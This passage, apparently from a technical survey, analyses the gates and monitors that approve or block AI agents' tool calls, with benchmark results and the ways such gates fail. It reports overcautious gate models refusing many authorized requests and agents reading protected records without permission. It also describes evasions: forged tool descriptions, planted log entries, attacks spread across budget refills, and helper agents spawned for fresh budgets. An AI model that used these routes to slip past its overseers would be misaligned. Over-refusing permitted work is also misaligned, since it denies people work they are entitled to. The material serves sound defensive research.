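The two language models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent checkers, and the rules and the model together are equivalent to about 2.1. The models may miss the same actions because those actions are hard to judge, because the models have similar weaknesses, or both. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation to how hard the actions are to judge, depending on the method, and doesn't identify the cause of the rest.

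A checker's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to other checkers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when Yang counted referrals to a person as misses, but the additions caught nothing that combinations of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions on its own, caught a few that those combinations had missed.

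The rules performed well, but developers had used many of the test cases to improve them. On cases from outside that process, the rules missed 53% of the actions, and their errors overlapped more with the language models' errors. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checkers either, and an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them.

Giving checkers different evidence can reduce the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes payment monitors that each read a different source, so a forged document fools only the monitor that reads it. If neither of two checkers has the record showing who owns a file, asking the second one adds little.

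Two checkers can both miss many of the same requests even when their errors are unrelated. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one pair of monitors both missed 190 of 344 requests, more than half and close to the 192 expected if their errors were independent.

Checkers wrongly block fewer calls in total when their errors are correlated than when they are independent, because more of their false blocks fall on the same calls. But combining checkers can create new errors. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defenses on a set of harmless requests. When the defenses were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one defense, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent. When the seven were combined into a working system, it refused 83%, because the defenses interfered with one another.

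### Harm from permitted steps

A gate can judge every call correctly and still allow a harmful sequence. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, so a gate that considers each call separately allows every restart, and the service stays unavailable.

The steps can also be spread across agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, imagine a company that tolerates 250,000 dollars of exposure in a day and has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars. If a price alert prompts every agent to buy at once, each order is within the agent's limit, but the total can be far over the company's.

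A gate can prevent this kind of harm only if it keeps a running total. The designs below differ mainly in what they count.

### Limits based on past runs

RATION sets limits before an agent starts work. A language model extracts any limits stated in the user's request, such as an approved recipient or a maximum of three emails. It also assigns the request to a category. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the total number of calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the agent's model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs in the same category.

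Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by 50%.

If future runs resemble past ones, about 5% of ordinary runs will exceed each threshold, and up to 15% will exceed at least one. Blocking them all would disrupt too much legitimate work, so asking the agent to reconsider is a sensible compromise. However, this won't stop a persistent agent, because a threshold of ten calls grows to about 50 after four such requests.

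Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks of planted instructions, using thresholds from runs of other tasks in the same benchmark. Each cell gives the result without and with RATION:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
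| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Most of this improvement came from rules about single calls. When Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time on AgentDyn, stated limits on single calls cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding stated totals then lowered it to 9.1%, tool lists to 5.9%, and thresholds from past runs to 1.4%. The two kinds of running total account for about a third of the reduction. On DTap's telecom tasks they account for only about 7%, and the thresholds from past runs didn't reduce attacks at all.

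RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one scenario where a web page the user had requested was missing, 83% of unprotected runs responded unsafely, compared with none of the runs with RATION. Unsafe responses included probing pages the user hadn't mentioned.

Attackers who knew the design and could make up to 200 attempts per task raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. They succeeded by altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, a false billing rule led the agent to report a $75.89 bill as $80. Every call was permitted, and RATION doesn't check the agent's final answer. Restoring the genuine descriptions reduced the attackers' success rate to 1.2%.

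The thresholds also depend on suitable past runs. If a request fits no category, RATION permits every tool and applies the loosest thresholds, so unfamiliar tasks get the least protection.

### Budgets for irreversible actions

Counting an agent's calls gives a cancelable order the same weight as a signed contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget for losses instead. Each action counts against it by a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. A ledger shared by all the agents reserves that amount before an action runs, and blocks the action if the total would exceed the budget.

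In the purchasing example, the charge is 52% of an order's value, so a 50,000-dollar order uses 26,000 dollars of the 250,000-dollar budget. The ledger would allow nine such orders and refuse the tenth.

In 300 simulated runs without the ledger, exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit, although every order passed its own check. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. The ledger kept every run within the limit when the charges were right. But it allowed only 14% of the orders in the sudden rush, and afterward it blocked routine orders until the budget was refilled.

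Wrong charges undermine this protection. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. In another test, the event that triggered the orders also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75% to 25%. Exposure then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, but the ledger still showed the company within budget because it had added up the charges as if the losses were independent.

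Shared causes like this are plausible in practice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded AgentDojo runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same outside action.

### Budgets for privileges

Parkinson and colleagues propose a privilege budget, with deductions for the permissions an agent holds. Extra permissions expire automatically, after at most 60 minutes for read access and 20 minutes for write access in their example. The agent can return them early to save its budget, and repeated requests increase the deductions.

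Some effects of a permission continue after the permission ends. Once an agent has read private data, its session stays marked as exposed to that data, even when the agent no longer has access. The gate can then block the agent from publishing anything for the rest of the session.

If $e_t$ is the weighted amount of extra permission held at time $t$, $b$ the starting budget, $r$ the refill rate and $\Delta$ any additional budget that the owner approves, then over a period of length $T$

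$$\int_0^T e_t\,dt\le b+rT+\Delta.$$

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, an agent has a budget of 600 units that refills by five units a minute, so it could use at most 900 units in an hour without further approval. If reading one code repository uses one unit a minute, the agent could access 15 repositories for the whole hour, before any surcharges. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, because an agent can copy a repository in much less time. They haven't tested whether agents would choose less powerful permissions to save budget.

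Both kinds of budget need protection against simple workarounds. An agent could start helpers and give each one a fresh budget, so Parkinson and colleagues make helpers share their parent's budget. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets budgets only shrink when one agent delegates to another. A patient attacker can also wait for the budget to refill. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated an attack spread over three budget periods, the ledger let through 72% of it.

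### Permissions and facts that change

An approval that was correct when the gate gave it can be wrong by the time the action runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from the security organization OWASP in which a purchasing agent gets approval for a series of purchases. Someone then lowers the user's spending limit, but the agent continues under the earlier approval. OWASP recommends rechecking authorization before each action and setting permissions to expire.

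Facts about the target can change too. Suppose the gate confirms that the contact file is internal, and then a colleague adds confidential clients before the email goes out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers have found it in ten open-source browser agents, where it arises because a web page can change after an agent plans its action.

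Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study this problem. They rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and combined tools so that less could happen between the check and the action. Together, these measures reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. A stricter approach for the contact file would be to record its version during the check and send the email only if the version hasn't changed.

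New tools and new models can also make an earlier assessment obsolete. A gate can deny any tool that nobody has reviewed, but a new model may be harder to notice. In Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches of actions were judged by a different version of a language model than the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model answered each call. An operator who doesn't save that field could be relying on error rates measured for another model.

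### Assurance-conditioned authorization

Shajari proposes making an agent's permissions depend on whether the evidence that justified them still applies. The design separates evidence that is valid, meaning authentic and current, from evidence that is applicable to present conditions. A test report on an old model can still be authentic after a new model replaces it, but it no longer describes the system in use. If $E_t$ is the available evidence at time $t$ and $X_t$ is the state of the system and its surroundings, only the evidence in

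$$E_t^*=\{e\in E_t:\ e\text{ is valid at }t\text{ and applicable to }X_t\}$$

can justify a permission. A policy determines which permissions that evidence supports, up to a maximum set by the person or organization responsible for the agent.

An operator could apply this to the gate itself. Suppose the office assistant may email files without approval because tests showed that its gate had a low miss rate with a particular model. If the model changes, those tests no longer apply, and the assistant would have to ask before emailing files until the operator has retested and recalibrated the gate.

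Shajari's system also numbers each version of an agent's permissions and attaches the current number to every approved action. Suppose the system approves a trade under version 41 and queues it. If new evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, the version becomes 42, and the system blocks the queued trade until it has checked it again.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the evidence, the prototype withdrew permission for live trading and cut the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000. It restored the original permissions when the market returned to normal. It also reduced permissions after a change of model, rejected an outdated approval before it reached the broker, and correctly ignored a change to the dashboard's color theme.

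These tests show that the prototype follows its rules when it receives information about what has changed. Shajari supplied the changes directly, so the tests don't show how many real changes a monitoring system would detect or how quickly. If the monitoring system misses a change, the old permissions stay in force. Someone also has to specify which evidence depends on which conditions, and omitting a dependency has the same effect.

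Shajari didn't compare the design with simpler ones, such as short-lived permissions that the gate checks again before each action. The tests covered only trading and didn't involve an outside broker that could reject an outdated order. With a real broker, permissions could change after the system's last check but before the trade takes effect. An attacker could also supply false evidence of a problem to make the system withdraw permissions that the agent needs.

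## Testing whether a gate follows permission

When a new model or tool makes old error rates obsolete, the operator has to retest the gate. The test has to show that the gate's decisions depend on permission, because a gate can also score well by blocking whatever looks dangerous.

### Changing only the permission

If every unauthorized case in a test is a deletion and every authorized case is a file read, a gate can get a perfect score by blocking every deletion and allowing every read, without checking permission. To rule this out, the tester keeps the action and its arguments the same and changes only the facts that determine whether the action is authorized.

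Each action then has an authorized and an unauthorized version. As in SudoBench, a gate passes the pair only if it allows the authorized version and blocks the unauthorized one. If a gate ignores permission and allows each call independently with probability $x$, it passes a pair with probability $x(1-x)$. This is at most 25%, and zero for a gate that always allows or always blocks.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark built on this principle. It has 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts, two authorized and two unauthorized. For example, an agent may issue a refund while a delegation is active but not after the delegation is revoked. The two authorized contexts often grant permission in different ways, such as an active delegation and an accepted handoff, so a gate has to recognize both.

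Three people with security experience independently labeled all 200 contexts. They agreed on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion. Jing and colleagues then tested eight gates on 40 of the scenarios, which gave 80 authorized and 80 unauthorized cases:

| Gate | Unauthorized operations allowed | Authorized operations completed | Cases without a usable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
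| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard did worst on unauthorized operations because it classifies harmful content, and an unauthorized refund doesn't have to contain any. The gates also had different prompts and output limits, so the table compares complete setups and doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

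The benchmark's other part has 1,594 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate formal access policies and that supplied the labels. On the 1,215 requests set aside for testing, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Safeguard, which had made no mistakes on the written scenarios, was right 84.2% of the time, mainly because it refused 174 of the 767 authorized requests. Under one policy, anyone who submitted an expense could edit it, and anyone who could edit an expense could view it, but Safeguard refused to let an employee view an expense she had submitted.

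Reports of a pair score should also include the two separate error rates. In DeputyBench, GPT 6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of pairs and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but Zhao and Lin found that the two agents failed in opposite ways. Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of authorized requests, compared with 7.3% for Neon. Neon read protected records without authorization in 34.3% of unauthorized cases, compared with 5.7% for Astra. The ranking also depended on the tasks. On the 42 tasks where policy restricted what the agent could read, Astra passed 72.2% of pairs and Neon passed 10.3%. On the other 58, Neon passed 94.8% and Astra passed 50.9%.

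### Changing something irrelevant

The tester should also keep the permission fixed and change a detail that shouldn't affect the decision. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) does this for gates that measure how strongly outside text influenced an action. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, the transfer is authorized whether the account number comes from the user's request or from a legitimate bank lookup.

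In all 24 matched cases, moving the value from the request to a tool result made the authorized action score as more like an attack. On average, this harmless change shifted the score more than switching to an unauthorized action did. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold to flag none of the authorized actions, it caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

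### Separating denials from failed reviews

A gate may block an unauthorized action because it judged the action correctly, or because it failed to produce an answer that the surrounding software could read. To separate the two, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for its decision in three formats: a direct answer; a longer review listing the policy's requirements, the model's findings and the supporting evidence; and the same review with software forcing the output into the correct format.

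| Format | Unauthorized operations allowed | Authorized operations completed | Cases without a usable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 160 |
| Longer review | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 | 125 of 160 |
| Longer review, format enforced | 0 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 160 |

The longer review had a miss rate of zero, but 58 of its 80 correct blocks came from badly formatted answers, and only 22 were real denials. When Jing and colleagues repeated the test three times with different random seeds, the model left between 117 and 124 of the 160 cases without a usable decision. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, run without its usual reasoning, left 48 to 50 cases undecided.

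The two problems need different fixes. Enforcing the format made every decision usable, whereas a stricter policy would have changed nothing. In a gate that allows a call when its check crashes, like the one by Reddy and colleagues, a similar failure would show up as a wrong permission. The tester should therefore count unusable decisions separately and record what the gate did with each one.

### Following individual requests

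Switching from the direct answer to the longer review with an enforced format raised the number of authorized operations completed from 60 to 71, with 13 new successes and two new failures. One of the new failures was a $75 refund under an employee's active delegation of up to $100. A company whose customer service depends on such refunds might reasonably reject the new version despite its better total.

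Jing and colleagues recommend a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Before changing the gate, the operator lists authorized requests that must still succeed and unauthorized ones that must still fail. For the office assistant, the list might include an employee emailing a confidential client file and a contractor attempting the same thing. The new gate passes only if it returns a usable, correct decision on every listed request.

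Random variation complicates this test. In the three repeated runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the same change of format produced a net loss of three authorized operations in one run and net gains of 12 and 27 in the others. An operator should therefore run each listed request several times before concluding that the change broke it.

In the same records, requiring a second reviewer's approval removed wrong approvals but also blocked some authorized requests. On the formal-policy requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 unauthorized requests. Requiring Safeguard's approval as well removed that error but blocked 171 authorized requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. By contrast, requiring Qwen3.5-27B's approval in addition to that of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight correct ones.

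With this mix of requests, adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are unauthorized, and the error rates stay the same, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{L}{B}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{171/767}{1/448}.$$

At $\pi=1\%$, a wrong approval would have to be about 9,900 times as bad. This figure is very uncertain because the benefit is a single corrected error.

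### Measuring what the gate leaves open

A test based on an agent's actual runs covers only the calls that the agent proposed. The gate might have allowed a harmful payment on the same run if the agent had attempted one. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing gates on calls that the agent never made.

Ajar starts with the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The benchmark's own solution reads the notice, lists the scheduled payments and raises the rent payment to 1,200. At each step, Ajar tests the gate on other possible calls, such as reading a different file, checking the account balance or redirecting another payment to an attacker. It records whether the gate would allow each call, without having to run it. Across all tasks, this produces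 10,471 tests.

If $E$ is the set of calls that the tasks don't need, and $w(c)$ is the weight for the harm that call $c$ could do, the gate's leakage is

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in E}w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the gate allows }c]}{\sum_{c\in E}w(c)}.$$

A reversible read of the user's own data has a weight of 1. A reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user has a weight of 9, and an irreversible action involving money or other people has a weight of 27. Blocking every call would reduce leakage to zero, so Ajar also measures the share of required calls that the gate allows.

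Sharma and colleagues tested five gates. Progent writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as results arrive. The others were CaMeL, AC4A, Claude Code's auto mode and the consumer permission predictor by Wu and colleagues. These results use Claude Sonnet 5 as the model behind each gate's decisions:

| Gate | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Tasks completed without the gate | Tasks completed with it |
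|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission predictor | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. CaMeL's leakage was low partly because it refused 41.5% of the calls that a task could reasonably include, compared with 8.8% for the permission predictor. A gate that allowed each task's required tools with any arguments had 35.5% leakage, while one that used the answer key to list the exact permitted arguments had 0.2%.

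The result for auto mode is harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues had to put each call in the system prompt to get auto mode's agent to propose it, and could score only the calls the agent then made. Auto mode also aims to block dangerous actions, not to limit an agent to the minimum a task needs.

Leakage counts an unneeded balance check as excess, although many users wouldn't object to one, so it isn't a miss rate. A call that reaches the user's goal with a different tool also counts as excess. The benchmark's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the other 73% depended on Ajar's rules for what a task needs. Leakage is most useful for finding dangerous calls that a gate would allow. Someone can then compare those calls with what the user authorized.

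### Testing the estimate separately

A gate can make the right decision from a wrong estimate, as in the contact-file example, so a tester should record both the estimate and the decision.

To test calibration, the tester groups labeled cases by type of action and by score, with narrow bands near the decision thresholds. Suppose the gate gives 200 emails an average probability of 10% of being unauthorized, and 31 of them are. The observed rate is 15.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%, so the gate understates the risk in that band. The tester must also check whether the scores separate authorized calls from unauthorized ones. If 2% of calls are unauthorized, a gate that outputs 2% for every call is calibrated on average, but its scores don't help identify the unauthorized calls.

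For a gate that uses context sets, the equivalent test is how often the set contains the true context. Overall coverage can hide a failure among the cases that matter most, as in this invented example:

| True verdict | Cases | Sets containing the true context | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 980 | 940 | 95.9% |
| Forbid | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The gate meets a 95% target, but it could be wrongly allowing half of the forbidden actions. It may be allowing fewer, because a set that omits the true context may contain another context that forbids the action. With only 20 forbidden cases, coverage among them could also be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The tester should repeat the calculation for groups such as messages from new suppliers. The average set size is worth reporting too, but the share of sets that lead to a single verdict is a better guide to how often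 the gate will have to ask.

The tester should then withhold facts one at a time. The all-contexts rule is a suitable pass criterion, and the gate in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows it, abstaining only when the missing fact could change the verdict. Suppose the tester removes the requester's role from a genuine request for a confidential client file. If the gate allows the email without checking the role, it fails the test even if the requester turns out to be an employee, because the gate lacked that information.

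Omitting a warning can affect a gate's decision as much as omitting a fact. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu gave models that monitor agents a claim that someone had authorized a risky action, with and without a note that nobody had verified the claim. Removing the note raised approvals from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Those models treated a claim without the note as if it were true, so an agent that drops the warning when it summarizes a message could get a forbidden action approved.

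Stronger models can't reliably recover a fact that the gate never receives. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested a language model that received only the user's input and the proposed action. It scored 0% on three of five kinds of pairs, and three stronger models tested on one of those kinds had the same problem.

### How many cases to test

Claude Code's 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. To estimate a miss rate near $m$ to within $h$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs approximately

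$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,m(1-m)}{h^2}$$

independent unauthorized actions. For a rate of 17%, that is about 217 actions for a margin of five percentage points and 1,355 for a margin of two. If only one call in 100 is unauthorized, the tester would have to label about 21,700 ordinary calls to find 217. Writing unauthorized cases directly is much less work, but they may be easier or harder to judge than the ones that occur in practice.

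Related cases contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If $N$ cases come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases when estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 contexts in AuthorizationPairs, in groups of four, would be worth about 80.

A bootstrap over groups is a simple way to allow for this. The tester draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many scenarios as the original, and then recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which scenarios the test included. Sharma and colleagues resampled their 97 tasks this way, rather than their 10,471 tests. Leakage barely changed when they used only a quarter of each task's tests, so writing more tests for the same tasks would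 have added little.

The intervals for the four gates run with two different models all overlapped, which is a reason not to rank gates on small differences. Overlap doesn't prove that two gates are equally good, and a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive because the gates were tested on the same questions.

A gate that uses a language model can also give different answers to the same input on different runs. On identical tests, the five gates repeated their earlier verdicts 91% to 98% of the time. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three runs, a larger difference than the gap between several of the gates in the table. Repeated runs measure this variation, but they don't count as additional cases.

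### Replays and live runs

Replaying recorded calls is quick and lets a tester give every gate the same input. But it doesn't show what the agent does after a gate blocks a call, which partly determines how much harm a wrong decision causes.

Ahad and colleagues ran 14 tasks live with and without a gate called AttriGuard, for 420 runs in all. In runs where outside text conflicted with what the user wanted, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. The sample is small, but it suggests that operators shouldn't assume a false block causes only a brief retry.

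The live runs also revealed a bug that a test of single calls would have missed. After some blocks, the tested version of AttriGuard skipped its usual check on the next group of tool calls. This affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, and two of those 18 had the unauthorized effect the experiment tested for.

When an agent fails after a block, the tester needs to check whether a permitted solution existed. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks while restricting their access to the network, files and administrator privileges. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents sometimes retried, looked for another route or gave up. Davidovich and colleagues found permitted solutions for 82 of the tasks, but the policy made the other seven impossible.

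The scoring also had faults. On one task, the automatic grader failed every attempt under the strict policy because it checked for a detail that the task didn't require. With a corrected grader, 80.6% of the same attempts passed.

A live test should check separately whether the agent finished the task and whether an attack took effect. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 2,500 trials of six coding agents with security settings switched on and off. Cutting off network access reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it reduced task completion by 24.5 percentage points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced successful attacks and increased task completion.

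### Unfamiliar tools and adaptive attacks

If a tester splits requests at random, the gate's developers may tune it on the same tools and policies that appear in the test. Jing and colleagues avoided this for the formal-policy requests by keeping all applications that shared a policy on the same side of the split. A tester can also split requests by tool, for example by using email and file tools for development and payment tools for the test.

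How researchers select tasks can also change a score. Zhao and Lin used early results from models to choose the tasks in their main test and make them harder, and Astra passed 59.8% of pairs on that test. They then wrote a separate set of 24 tasks and froze it before running any of the models they planned to test. Astra scored 93.1% on this set. The two sets also differ in language and content, so neither figure is a general success rate.

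Standard attacks become less informative as models improve. Sharma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's usual attack no longer worked on their agent even without a gate, so a low attack success rate with a gate would not have shown that the gate worked. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead creates unauthorized tool calls for each task and submits them directly, which tests whether the gate would block them regardless of what might lead an agent to make them.

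To find out whether an attacker can deceive the gate with false evidence, the tester needs attackers who know how the gate works and can change their approach after each denial. Submitting calls directly doesn't test this. The tester should report how many attempts the attackers had and what they learned from each one. The 29 failed attempts against Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, weren't independent, because the same model made them all and learned from each denial. Even 29 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%.

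### What a report of gate accuracy should state

A reader needs at least four facts to interpret a gate's error rates:

- Who set the labels, and by what rule. Yang and colleagues used an answer key, whereas Anthropic relied on objections from employees and later reviews.
- What scope the user or operator had stated, since the coding agents' checkers made far fewer errors once the request included it.
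- What the gate could see. In simulations for *CAGE*, where permission often depended on data that a tool returned, a gate that decided before seeing the data was wrong 28% to 33% of the time. One that saw the data was wrong 0.4% to 0.7% of the time.
- How common violations were. Half of the cases in AuthorizationPairs were unauthorized, and 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's blocks were correct. With the same error rates and one unauthorized call in 100, only about 5% of its blocks would be.
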